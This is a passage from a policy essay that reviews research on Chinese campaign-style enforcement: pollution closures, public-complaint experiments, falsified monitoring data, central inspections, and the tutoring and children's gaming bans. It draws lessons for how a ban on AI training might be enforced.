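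Van der Kamp's evidence that closures are a tool for controlling officials comes partly from government documents. Ministries sent local regulators lists of firms to close or shrink by a deadline, and her interviews confirmed that these were orders from above. Places with low government revenue per head received more of these orders. *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (van der Kamp, 2023), a chapter of the book, found that cities where officials had been under-enforcing pollution rules were more likely to face blunt force closures than cities with high pollution or excess industrial capacity. This counts against the official explanation that the closures were meant to eliminate outdated industry.

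Goron suggested a simpler explanation, that poor cities may close factories because they cannot afford to monitor them. Van der Kamp agreed that this sometimes happens. A local official had told her so, and added that closing every factory also spares regulators an investigation into who had let the polluters off. But her data cover orders from higher levels of government, not closures that cities chose for themselves. She also pointed out that closures save money only on inspections, while the city loses jobs and tax revenue, and the poorest places have the most trouble recovering. Cost alone would therefore be a poor reason for local officials to choose closures.

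Her reply deals with cities acting on their own, but she conceded that ministries might still order closures because they know a poor city has too few inspectors. A bureau without money will also under-enforce the rules however loyal its officials are, so the chapter's main finding does not fully separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

Under either explanation, leaders would have a reason to enforce an AI ban bluntly. If they distrusted local officials, or had few inspectors who could tell AI training from other computing, they would be tempted to shut down whole data centres. That would also cut off AI services the ban was not meant to stop, and the businesses using them would press for exceptions.

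A rule can be easy to check without closing any facilities. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency had few staff and could not accurately measure individual firms' emissions, so the government required firms to install particular equipment. Inspectors only had to check that it was there. Sealed meters or a register of chips could serve the same purpose in a data centre. But firms can stop using the equipment. Some Chinese factories installed pollution controls during a crackdown and switched them off as soon as officials lost interest.

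Democracies use blunt force too, and van der Kamp's book includes cases from India, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. She expects blunt force to be harsher and last longer in authoritarian states, where leaders can suppress public opposition.

### What closures do to firms that obeyed

Enforcement deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to lose more by breaking a rule than by complying. Suppose a campaign gives every firm in the earlier example a 50% chance of a closure that costs 20 billion yuan, whether or not it broke the rule. Each firm then expects to lose 10 billion yuan either way, so breaking the rule still leaves a firm 1 billion yuan better off than complying.

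Some Chinese factory owners have found that following the rules does not protect them from being shut down. The city of Foshan published a list of ceramics companies that had to close by the end of the year, without telling them which standards they had failed. The owners complained that they would have tried to meet the standards if they had known them. In 2013 Anhui province ordered all its firecracker makers to dismantle their equipment, including those that had followed the rules. Twenty-four owners sued and won, but the government did not pay the compensation the court had ordered. After a crackdown on waste recycling in southern China, one surviving owner refused to move to a cleaner industrial park because he doubted that moving would protect him from the next crackdown.

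*Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* (2019) describes a partial remedy. Authorities can put firms with a good record on a "white list" and promise to exempt them from the next campaign, which gives firms a reason to comply again. A ban that allowed small training runs and prohibited large ones would need a similar promise. Otherwise a developer that stayed below the limit could still lose its data centre in a general shutdown.

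Closures also tend to spare the most powerful firms, because local officials often help choose which category of firm to close. A disproportionate number of the roughly 6,000 firms in van der Kamp's data were small private companies with informal workers, who were least able to resist. The biggest polluters largely escaped, so Linyi's decision to close its largest factories was unusual. If provinces chose the targets of an AI ban this way, they might close university labs and minor start-ups but spare the leading local AI company.

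Pressure from above can remove this protection. A county government in Guangdong had long given a large textile company tax breaks and lenient treatment. When higher levels of government demanded action on the textile industry, the county could no longer protect the company.

### Campaigns and what remains afterwards

These closures are an extreme form of campaign-style enforcement, which is common in China. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes long periods of lax enforcement followed by short periods of strong, coercive enforcement. An ordinary campaign increases inspections and fines but leaves firms to decide how to respond, whereas blunt force physically stops them from operating.

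Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, attribute the effect of enforcement campaigns to the extra resources they bring and the way they redistribute power within the government. In their study of China's energy and emissions policy under the 2006–2010 five-year plan, campaigns improved compliance when they gave officials incentives and established a clear hierarchy of authority. Both are hard to maintain once the leadership turns to other priorities.

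Several studies found that central enforcement reduced pollution only slightly or temporarily. *Can police patrols prevent pollution?* (van der Kamp, 2021) found that pollution returned to its earlier level after central inspections. According to *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China* (van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), enforcement became stricter and more frequent as the central government took more control, but pollution hardly fell because local interests still kept enforcement too weak.

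There are exceptions to the usual criticism that enforcement campaigns have no long-term effect. *Can campaign-style enforcement work* (Wang, Wang and Yin, 2022) found that campaigns in several provinces reduced straw burning by farmers, and found evidence of a long-term effect. Smoke from a burning field is visible from far away, which may have helped. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) argue that campaigns have longer effects when the central government holds real as well as formal authority over a matter.

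Shen and colleagues describe a way to make the effects last. In 2016 the central government began sending inspection teams to the provinces in waves at irregular intervals, so officials and firms had to expect another visit even between waves. The 2023 version of the study found that influential firms no longer committed more violations than other firms after the inspections began. The 2025 version reports more cautiously that the gap narrowed significantly, including between waves.

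This does not necessarily contradict van der Kamp's finding that pollution returned. Shen and colleagues compared influential firms with other firms, and the difference between the two groups could shrink while total pollution went back up. Their data also end in 2018 and so cover only about two years of inspections.

Punishing officials personally may work better than inspecting factories. Van der Kamp told Goron that corruption investigations are associated with falls in pollution, while central inspections seem to have little long-term effect. Corruption investigations make officials more likely to be caught and increase the punishment they face. They also break up the relationships through which firms buy protection.

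Temporary enforcement would be less useful against AI development than against pollution. A factory that pollutes between enforcement campaigns does damage roughly in proportion to how long it operates, and a demolished factory can't simply restart. An AI developer that pauses a training run keeps its chips, its software and a saved copy of the unfinished model, so it can resume when the inspectors leave. It needs only a few months of weak enforcement to finish the model, and can then copy the weights to other places. A government would therefore have to prevent any long gap in enforcement.

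### When a restriction should hold

This theory implies that a restriction on private firms is most likely to hold when it has few targets, it forbids a visible activity, the officials enforcing it have no stake in the industry, and top leaders remain attentive to it.

When a restriction covers few firms, the central government can monitor them itself and rely less on local officials, as China's did with coal-fired power plants. Between 2005 and 2010 it used subsidies and routine inspections, instead of mass closures, to get most plants to install equipment that removes sulphur. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 3.9% a year. The plants were also largely state-owned, unlike private AI companies. A ban limited to frontier developers would cover few companies, but one that also restricted small clusters of chips would cover many more.

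Officials can catch firms more easily when violations are visible, and leaders can catch officials more easily too. People outside the government can also help, because local officials fear that public complaints will attract their superiors' attention. The public would probably be less help in policing AI training, because neighbours can smell a chemical plant but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a model.

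Officials lose little by enforcing a rule when they have no interest in the industry it restricts. In China, reforms that began in 2016 made city environmental bureaus answer more to the province and less to the city government, whose revenue depended on the polluters. The same change would be less effective for AI, because provincial governments have subsidised the industry too. A central agency with its own inspectors would have less reason to protect a particular company, although it might still share the national leadership's desire for a strong AI industry.

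Sustained attention from the leadership matters because officials and firms respond to the enforcement they expect next year as well as to current enforcement. Each wave of inspections makes further inspections more credible, while each retreat makes them less so. The easing of the platform crackdown showed that sustained attention is hard to guarantee in advance. Having few targets would help, because the leadership could watch a handful of companies with far less effort than it needed for factories in 269 cities.

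## Field experiments and monitoring data from China's pollution control

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether officials who fail to enforce a rule are unaware that firms are breaking it, or know and prefer to do nothing. In China's pollution control, outsiders can tell, because the government measures what large factories emit and publishes the readings. Researchers have used these data to run randomised experiments on factories and city governments.

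Greenstone, He and colleagues (2021) found in *China's War on Pollution* that China's national level of fine particles fell by about 40% in the five years after its 2013 peak, and satellites recorded a similar decline. But the government tightened standards, changed officials' targets and built new monitors at about the same time, so the national trend cannot show which kind of pressure made officials and firms comply.

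### Complaints about violations that officials could already see

At the start of 2020 the environment ministry's automatic monitors covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Since 2013 local authorities have had to publish the hourly readings alongside the legal limits. Regulators therefore had almost all the information they needed, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit at some point in 2019.

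In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of complaints from members of the public by randomly dividing all 24,620 plants into three groups. When a plant in the public group (a seventh of the total) broke a pollution limit, a volunteer posted about it on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. For plants in the private group (five-sevenths), a volunteer made much the same complaint privately, by direct message, on a government website, or by phoning a government hotline or the firm itself. The remaining seventh were a control group, and volunteers made no complaints about their violations.

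The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Each day a computer program listed the plants whose readings had exceeded their limits in the previous 24 hours. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant belonged to then removed false alarms, such as high readings from a sensor that was still running after production had stopped. They confirmed 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

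On an average day, about 94 of every 10,000 plants in the control group broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that number by 24%, to about 71, and public complaints reduced it by 62%, to about 36. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' exhaust by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. Private complaints had no statistically significant effect on either.

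The researchers assigned plants at random, so differences in size, industry or past behaviour are unlikely to explain these results. Regulators also learned nothing new about emissions from the complaints, only that someone objected. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that enforcement had been weak mainly because officials were under too little public pressure, not because they lacked capacity.

That conclusion applies to violations that were fairly easy to stop. The researchers joined a few inspections and found that almost all the large polluters already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Under public pressure, plants more often kept their emissions below 40% of the limit, which suggests they had turned the equipment back on. To obey a ban, an AI company would have to give up its next product, so the same pressure would probably affect it less.

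### Why ten "likes" made a difference

The researchers paid a marketing company to add "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the Weibo posts. These posts received about ten on average, while the others received fewer than one. Officials replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the rate was about six percentage points higher for the promoted ones. Their replies to promoted posts were twice as long, and the chance of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65%. The 62% fall in violations is an average over both kinds of post, so ordinary posts alone would probably have reduced violations somewhat less.

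Officials in two cities said that local politicians often told them unofficially not to let enforcement hurt production or jobs, but that a protest about pollution could end an official's career. This might be why they would care about even a little publicity, since a complaint that other people can see might lead to a protest, while a private message is much less likely to.

The timing of bureau chiefs' terms fits this explanation. Before the experiment, cities had more violations if their chief was in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer. These chiefs also responded more strongly to public complaints during the experiment. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers could not assign chiefs to cities at random.

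In a randomly chosen half of the direct messages, the volunteer also threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government. The threat had no measurable effect, which seems to contradict the idea that officials enforce a rule when their superiors are likely to find out. Buntaine and colleagues suggest that superiors could already see complaints filed through the official system, so local officials learned nothing new from the threat. But those superiors could have acted on the complaints and often had not, and officials fear exposure only if their superiors are likely to punish what they find. The central government wants industrial output as well as clean air, and it may accept some violations as long as they do not cause public anger.

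### Whether enforcement only moved elsewhere

An experiment like this can overestimate how much complaints reduce pollution. Suppose a bureau has ten inspectors and sends them all to plants that have attracted complaints. Plants in the control group could then pollute more, which would widen the gap between the groups even if total pollution stayed the same.

The researchers also randomised across cities to check whether inspectors were just shifting their attention from control plants to plants with complaints. In 60% of cities they put 95% of the plants in one of the complaint groups, and in the other 40% of cities they put 70% in those groups. If inspectors were just shifting their attention, control plants should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints, but the researchers found no significant difference.

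If anything, more complaints seem to have improved compliance citywide. Among plants in the complaint groups, violations were 20% less likely in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, and the air in the 95% cities contained about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide. Both results are only weakly significant, so they are better evidence against a large shift in pollution than for a general deterrent. The air readings came from government stations separate from the plants' own sensors, so it is less likely that firms merely falsified their data.

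Volunteers took less than five minutes to file a complaint. The researchers estimate that complaining publicly about every violation in China would prevent 51,000 violations a year for about 170,000 yuan in labour. The estimate assumes that officials would still worry about such posts once they saw them every day, and that the leadership would let the campaign continue. In her interview with van der Kamp, Goron pointed out that China's environmental groups depend on the "conditional tolerance" of the central authorities.

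### Cities that reported cleaner air than they had

Public pressure of this kind depends on accurate readings, and for years many of China's air pollution figures were too low. Local environmental bureaus measured the air in their own cities and sent the results to Beijing, which used them to judge local leaders but did not validate them. A bureau could make its city's leaders look better by leaving out the worst hours or reporting a lower number.

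The ministry then connected monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to Beijing and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the date each city joined the network to estimate how inaccurate the earlier reports had been. The paper's regression discontinuity design compares measurements from just before and just after that date, assuming nothing else relevant changed at that point.

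Suppose a city's air contains 100 micrograms of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) per cubic metre on both the day before the switch to automated reporting and the day after. If the bureau reports 65 on the first day and the automated system reports 100 on the second, the bureau had been hiding 35 micrograms. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment cannot explain a jump.

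The comparison covered 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation. There was no jump at the same time in weather conditions, satellite measurements of haze, or readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities.

Some cities could choose when to switch, and they might have hidden the change by picking a date when the air was getting cleaner. In the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The deadlines fell on 1 January, during China's most polluted season, so Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that joined in January 2013 with cities that had not yet joined. Reported pollution stayed higher in the cities that had joined for the rest of the year.

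Officials seem to have falsified readings of PM10, the pollutant that mattered most to their careers because it determined the main pollution index more than 90% of the time. After monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

The size of the jump also varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with data good enough for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to understate their pollution more. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not reliably predict understatement, so ordinary career incentives may have been enough to make officials falsify the figures.

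This design gives strong evidence that the earlier reports were false, but it cannot show that accurate reports led cities to clean up. The result also comes from outdoor government stations, and sensors inside a factory may be easier to manipulate. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from sensors at coal power plants with satellite data after the government tightened the limit on sulphur dioxide. Both showed a fall in sulphur dioxide, but they agreed less well in areas where the limit had tightened most. Tampering is one possible explanation, since plants in those areas had the most to gain from it. A meter in a company's data centre would be more like a power plant's sensor than an outdoor station.

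### Rating city governments in public

Pressure on a whole city government can have longer-lasting effects than a complaint about one plant. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed 50 cities from 2015 to 2020. The researchers and a Chinese environmental group scored each city on whether it published the environmental information that national rules require, such as inspection results and factory emissions. They published the scores of 25 cities, chosen at random within matched pairs, and kept the other 25 secret. The scores measured only disclosure, so a city with terrible air could still score well.

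Publishing the scores raised them by about seven points out of 100 in the first year. Air pollution in the rated cities then fell by 8 to 10% relative to the other cities over the next five years, though the air took about a year to improve. Satellite data confirmed the improvement, so the rated cities had not just manipulated their air monitors. Heavily polluting firms had 37% fewer days with violations, and enforcement actions, such as inspections, rose by 90%.

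These effects are large for a seven-point rise in disclosure. The new information may have helped outsiders put pressure on officials, but the officials may also have worked harder simply because someone was publicly grading them. The experiment cannot fully separate these two explanations.

The researchers also picked cities they expected to respond, which had healthy budgets and depended less on a few large firms. A city that relies on one big employer would probably have responded less. Similarly, a local government with a leading AI developer might protect it from a ban.

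### Inspectors from Beijing

The central government can also apply pressure directly. In its first full round of environmental inspections, which ended in late 2017, teams spent about a month in each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, report that the teams investigated more than 135,000 complaints, punished over 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. The fines totaled 1.4 billion yuan, less than 50,000 yuan per punished company, so most owners probably worried more about closure or detention.

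Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. Inspection teams reached different provinces at different times, and local governments learned of a visit only shortly before it began, so the researchers could compare plants in cities under inspection with similar plants elsewhere. Sulphur dioxide near the inspected plants fell by 25 to 27% during the visits, but returned to its earlier level within two to three months after the inspectors left.

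The plants had a good reason to start polluting again, since by one estimate running the equipment that removes sulphur costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Pollution rose again soonest at plants that answered to the central government, probably because city officials have trouble disciplining a company that outranks them. Private AI developers don't have that formal rank, but a city might find it nearly as hard to confront one that the leadership regards as a national champion.

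Beijing could have seen the pollution rebound in its own data, because the air monitors were automated by then. Karplus and Wu suggest that the inspections were a visible show of the central government's effort but brought no lasting improvement. They also note that when the first round began, it was unclear whether there would be another. The government announced plans for repeat inspections only after the first round ended, so a plant manager in 2016 had little reason to keep paying to cut pollution once the inspectors had left.

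Other studies disagree about how long the effects lasted. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the improvement continued after the inspections, mainly for PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* described the effect as "rather limited" and found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. Shen and colleagues found that influential firms behaved better even between waves, which supports a lasting effect, but van der Kamp told Goron that inspections appear to have had limited long-term effects on pollution.

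The immediate effect of inspections is easier to measure than the lasting one, partly because inspectors eventually visited every province. Early on, researchers could compare inspected places with places still waiting for a visit, but by late 2017 no such places were left. The study of coal plants suggests that the improvement did not last. It is probably the best guide to how individual firms react, because it measured the air close to them, while citywide averages also include pollution from traffic and household heating.

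Some firms did make longer-term changes. *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance* (Dong, Huang and Li, 2025) covers companies listed on China's stock exchanges between 2012 and 2019. After inspections, heavy polluters increased their spending on environmental projects relative to other firms. The effect was stronger among small firms and weaker in cities where government and business had close ties. But spending doesn't prove compliance, because a company can buy equipment to satisfy an inspector and later leave it switched off.

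The link that van der Kamp found between corruption investigations and lower pollution is weaker evidence than the experiment with public complaints, because corruption investigations don't happen at random. Investigators may go to cities where other things are changing, such as the local leadership or the main industry, and those changes could also reduce pollution.

According to China Policy's *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* (2025), regulations issued in May 2025 made the central government's inspections more permanent by giving them a higher legal status and formal procedures. That month, eight teams went to five provincial-level regions and three large state-owned power companies. Inspecting the companies directly may help with the problem that Karplus and Wu found, since a central team does not have to defer to a firm that outranks the city. This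 system took about a decade to develop after the first inspections, and a ban on AI training would need something similar from the start.

### Whether anyone would complain about a training run

If China wanted to stop AI training, it might begin by putting meters in every data centre and sending the readings to Beijing. This would make it harder for a city to hide a training run from the central government, but even perfect meters would not make anyone stop the run. AI regulators would be in much the same position as environmental bureaus in 2019, which could see violations on their screens and often did nothing about them.

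In the factory experiment, public complaints supplied the missing pressure. The volunteers worked from published data, so they did not need to live near a plant. People could complain about a training run in the same way if the government published a list of data centres that appeared to be training large models. It would probably be reluctant, since the list would reveal how much computing power each company had and where.

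Even if the data were public, few people might use them. While the experiment was running, other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints in China, but only 5,478, or 2%, were about violations by the monitored plants. Most of the complaints were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. A data centre's neighbours might complain about noise or the power supply, but not about training, which they could not detect.

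Officials would also have less reason to fear a complaint about AI training. They took the Weibo posts seriously because pollution had led to protests before. An unfinished model has not harmed anyone, and the danger that would justify a ban is hard to see and would not be confined to one city. People who had lost their jobs to AI might well protest, but probably against products already in use.

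Competitors would have a stronger motive to complain. A developer that had stopped training would lose customers to one that carried on in secret, and would know what to look for, such as unusual purchases of chips or engineers who had suddenly stopped publishing. Employees could also report their own company, at considerable personal risk. These complaints would probably be made privately to the authorities, and in the experiment private complaints had less effect than public ones. A large company might get more attention than a volunteer, but JD.com's complaint about Alibaba did not lead to an antitrust investigation for years.

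Even public pressure as effective as the Weibo posts might not be enough to enforce a ban on advanced AI. If each of six frontier developers had a 10% chance of secretly training a forbidden model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be about 47%. If public pressure reduced each developer's chance by 62%, to 3.8%, the chance of at least one violation would still be about 21%. A 62% fall in violations is a great success against pollution because each violation adds only a little to the total harm, whereas a single forbidden AI model could defeat the purpose of the ban.

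## What happened after China banned tutoring firms and limited children's gaming

In July 2021, during its crackdown on internet platforms, China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. This ban resembles a halt on AI development more than pollution control does, because the leadership wanted a large private business to stop, whereas factories only had to run more cleanly. China had also limited how long children could play online games in 2019. Gaming companies could stay open but had to turn children away at certain hours. Researchers have studied how both companies and families responded to each restriction.

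### An industry closed within months

Chinese parents pay for tutoring because competition for places at good schools and universities is intense. The Star's *China education* (2023) put the tutoring industry's size before the ban at $70 billion, while *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites $200–300 billion for 2019. The three biggest companies employed more than 170,000 people, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times.

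The government had been trying to lighten children's workload since 1988, with little success, partly because its rules were vague and hard to monitor. The CPC Central Committee and State Council, at the top of the Party and the government, then issued a new order, *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework* (2021). It called for an effective reduction in homework, tutoring and family spending within one year and "remarkable results" within three.

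China's new rules on tutoring were much easier to check than the earlier ones. The authorities would not license new companies to tutor children in grades 1 to 9 (roughly ages 6 to 15) in academic subjects, and existing ones had to become non-profit. These companies could not teach at weekends or in school holidays, or in person after 8:30 on weekday evenings. They also could not advertise or raise money on the stock market, and regulators could monitor their bank accounts. Art and sports lessons were exempt, and companies teaching older pupils could still make a profit.

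The education ministry set up a department to supervise tutoring companies, as the Australian Department of Education noted, but local governments did most of the enforcement. They inspected premises, sent undercover visitors and published the names of violators. China Daily's *China reiterates implementation of double reduction policy* describes a later ministry order to keep blacklists and take tip-offs from the public.

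Shares in the leading companies lost about 60% of their value on the day of the announcement. By the end of 2021 the number of academic tutoring organisations had fallen by more than 80%, according to official data in The Star's *China crushes rumours of after-school tutoring comeback with huge fine* (2026). After a year it had fallen by more than 90%. TAL Education, an industry leader listed in New York, stopped teaching academic subjects to grades 1 to 9 in mainland China in December 2021, and its revenue fell by 76.8% in the next financial year.

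### What the closures cost

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, used online job advertisements and company registrations to estimate the economic damage from the tutoring ban. Because the ban covered the whole country, they compared cities with more and fewer school-age children, assuming that cities with more children had more tutoring to lose. A city with 10,000 more children lost about 50 more education-related job openings a month.

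Within four months of the ban, job advertisements from tutoring firms fell by 89%. Half as many new firms registered as before, and three times as many closed. According to the study's abstract, the ban led to 3 million job losses over those four months. But that figure is based on job advertisements, which don't record dismissals, and *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), a summary of the study, refers to job openings instead. Reuters put actual job losses in the tens of thousands.

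The researchers also estimate that the government lost at least 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in value-added tax over 18 months. Like the figure for job openings, this is a rough extrapolation from differences between cities.

Arts and sports firms also shrank after the tutoring ban, even though the government wanted children to do more of both activities. This was partly because many entrepreneurs owned both tutoring firms and arts or sports firms. Including the arts and sports firms roughly doubled the estimated damage to the sector. A halt on AI training could similarly hurt the chatbot and cloud businesses of the companies that do the training.

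### Whether children stopped being tutored

In late 2023, Liu, Meng and colleagues surveyed 10,120 mothers online about their children's tutoring in each year since 2019. To measure how strictly each city enforced the tutoring ban, they counted official web pages and news articles that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosures in connection with the policy. They counted separately for each city in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

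They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two groups. For example, if tutoring enrolment rose from 40% to 50% in cities with lax enforcement and from 40% to 56% in cities with strict enforcement, the estimated effect of strict enforcement would be 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount under equal enforcement. Enrolment did move similarly in the two groups in 2019 and 2020, before the ban.

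Tutoring enrolment was between 2 and 6.6 percentage points higher in cities with stricter enforcement than in the laxest cities, and Liu and colleagues estimate that household spending on tutoring was 18–62% higher. Individual lessons accounted for most of the increase. The effect on enrolment was largest where enforcement was fairly strict and smaller in the strictest cities, perhaps because tutors had become hard to find. Families in the poorest quarter did not buy more tutoring, and their children fell in their class rankings, although the ban was supposed to reduce inequality.

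The researchers conclude that the ban increased tutoring, but comparing cities with strict and lax enforcement cannot show this on its own, because the ban applied in all of them. If the ban had cut enrolment by 10 points everywhere and strict enforcement had then raised it by 5 in some cities, the researchers would have found an increase of 5 points even though enrolment had fallen in every city.

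Illegal tutoring could also be driving the enforcement index, because a city with a lot of it will probably produce more news about violations. When the researchers used only official documents, the effect on enrolment shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, though tutored children were still more likely to have individual lessons. A check against a national household survey, which covered only about 1,400 children in 2022, gave mostly similar results, but none was statistically significant.

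Other research suggests that academic tutoring became less common. *The Impact of the "Double Reduction" Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2024) compared pilot cities with other cities and found that participation and spending fell. Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) reports a Peking University survey in which participation had dropped to 13.5% by 2023. According to Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets* (2026), the average household's spending on academic tutoring fell from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 in 2022.

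In the survey by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, 66% of children had some tutoring in 2023. That figure includes art and sports lessons, and the mothers in their online sample were better educated than those in a national survey of urban families. Parents may also hide illegal tutoring from interviewers. The China Project's *China's education reform is resulting in overworked teachers* (2022) describes a survey in which about 83% of students said they had taken no outside tutoring since the crackdown. Yet in another survey that year, nearly 90% of parents said they would not give it up. The education ministry's figure of a 40% fall in parents' spending, reported in China Daily's *Gains made in reducing school stress*, covers only legal spending, so it doesn't measure the black market either.

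Fewer children probably received academic tutoring after the ban, while the families who continued paid more. Liu and Bray (2025) found in *Parental heuristics and demand for private tutoring* that some parents kept buying lessons through hidden channels at higher prices. The Star's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs* (2023) describes a Shanghai mother who had paid about 20,000 yuan a year for small classes. When the learning centres collapsed, she hired a home tutor for nearly 2,000 yuan a week.

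Tutoring could therefore have continued despite the collapse that Huang and colleagues measured. A tutor working in a family's living room has no company registration and places no job advertisements, so this work does not appear in the data.

Some tutoring companies also survived by describing their services differently. Liu and colleagues looked at listings in a Chinese map app and found no large fall in the number of tutoring centres, despite the collapse in registrations. Reuters found mathematics courses sold as "logical thinking", and an English school that taught science in English to avoid calling its lessons English classes. The Standard's *Education rules just got stricter* lists other disguises the ministry had identified, such as hiring a tutor as a housekeeper or running classes as a summer camp.

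Parents also found other ways to compete. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026) cites a study that found the restrictions raised property values in good school districts. It also cites research on South Korea, a democracy, where curfews on tutoring centres did not reduce the hours or money that families spent on tutoring, so persistent demand is not peculiar to China. China's government was, however, able to close most of the registered companies within five months.

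### Fewer inspections, then a large fine

The government never announced that it was relaxing the ban, and in January 2024 it told local officials to enforce the policy more vigorously. But later that year, industry figures and analysts told Reuters that the government had tacitly consented to the industry growing again, because the economy was weak and many young people were out of work. Local inspections had become much less frequent. One mother recalled that tutors used to close the curtains during lessons but no longer seemed to. The number of active licences held by for-profit tutoring centres outside school had risen by 11.4% between January and June.

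The ban on academic tutoring remained in place, though. In January 2026, The Star reported that Beijing's market regulator had imposed an unusually heavy fine of 67.28 million yuan on a local company that had earned more than 15.8 million yuan from unlicensed lessons between 2023 and 2025.

A 2023 regulation sets the fine at one to five times the illegal proceeds. For a firm with no costs, even the maximum fine would be a deterrent only if the chance of punishment were above one in five. A firm with high costs has less to gain, so a smaller chance would deter it. But a teacher at a licensed centre in Shanghai told the newspaper that weekend classes were now rarely punished unless someone reported them. By obeying the rules, her centre was also losing pupils to unregistered competitors.

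The Straits Times' *Small classes in China a big shift in education plan* reports that on 2 December 2026, the Party and government offices that issued the 2021 order published new guidance on schools. According to VietNamNet's *Dạy thêm trái phép gia tăng sau 5 năm*, the guidance again demands strict control of academic tutoring, and local governments have been enforcing existing restrictions unevenly. A mother in Shanghai said she found home tutors through brokers outside the school gate, but that open group classes had become much less common. Xiong Bingqi, who runs an education research institute, warned that tutoring would keep moving underground unless the government met the demand for it.

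Schoolteachers are another possible source of illegal lessons. The government's annual list of banned practices in schools grew from 12 items in 2024 to 20 in 2026, according to China Services Info's *Ministry sets 20 red lines for schools*. One of the additions forbids teachers from seeking profits "through disguised means".

The tutoring ban has now lasted more than five years, far longer than the eighteen months of intense pressure on internet platforms. So China's leaders can keep a profitable business illegal for years, even when they tolerate some violations. But unlike the tutoring ban, a halt on AI would give foreign rivals a significant advantage.

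### Limits on children's gaming

From November 2019, Chinese rules limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Each games company had to find out its players' ages and enforce the limits. In September 2021, the government tightened the rules to allow play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

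*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined 7.04 billion hours of play in the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 limits began. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play. It covered about 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population, which means many people must have had more than one.

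The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The average weekly share of profiles that met this definition rose from 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change as practically important only if the odds of heavy play doubled, and this increase was far smaller. Belgium, Russia and Sweden had larger increases over the same weeks, so the Chinese rules probably did not cause the rise. The researchers also followed 10,000 individual profiles and found no fall in heavy play.

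The researchers found no fall in play after the stricter limits of 2021 either. The share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%, and average playing time rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

But the data do not include players' ages, and most of the players were probably adults. Tencent, one of China's largest games companies, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020, after the first limits took effect. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The rate varied by much more than that from week to week, so the study could have missed even a completely successful policy.

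The 2021 data also suggest that adults accounted for most of the recorded play. The 11 weeks before the change included the school summer holidays, when children have more time to play, yet play increased afterwards. Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data cover an enormous number of hours but seem too weak to show whether they are right.

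Children could have evaded the limits by borrowing an adult's account, a known loophole, or by moving to games whose makers did not check ages. Large companies such as Tencent have reported complying with the rules, but Unity's data come mainly from smaller developers and cover more than a million games, probably from tens of thousands of companies. Many of those companies would struggle to verify every player's age, and officials would struggle to check every company. If children moved from large companies' games to those of smaller companies, Tencent could truthfully report that minors were playing its games less, even though their total playing time had stayed the same.

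From 2011 to 2021, a similar law in South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and early morning. A study based on players' own reports found no reduction in playing time.

### Whether small AI developers could replace large ones

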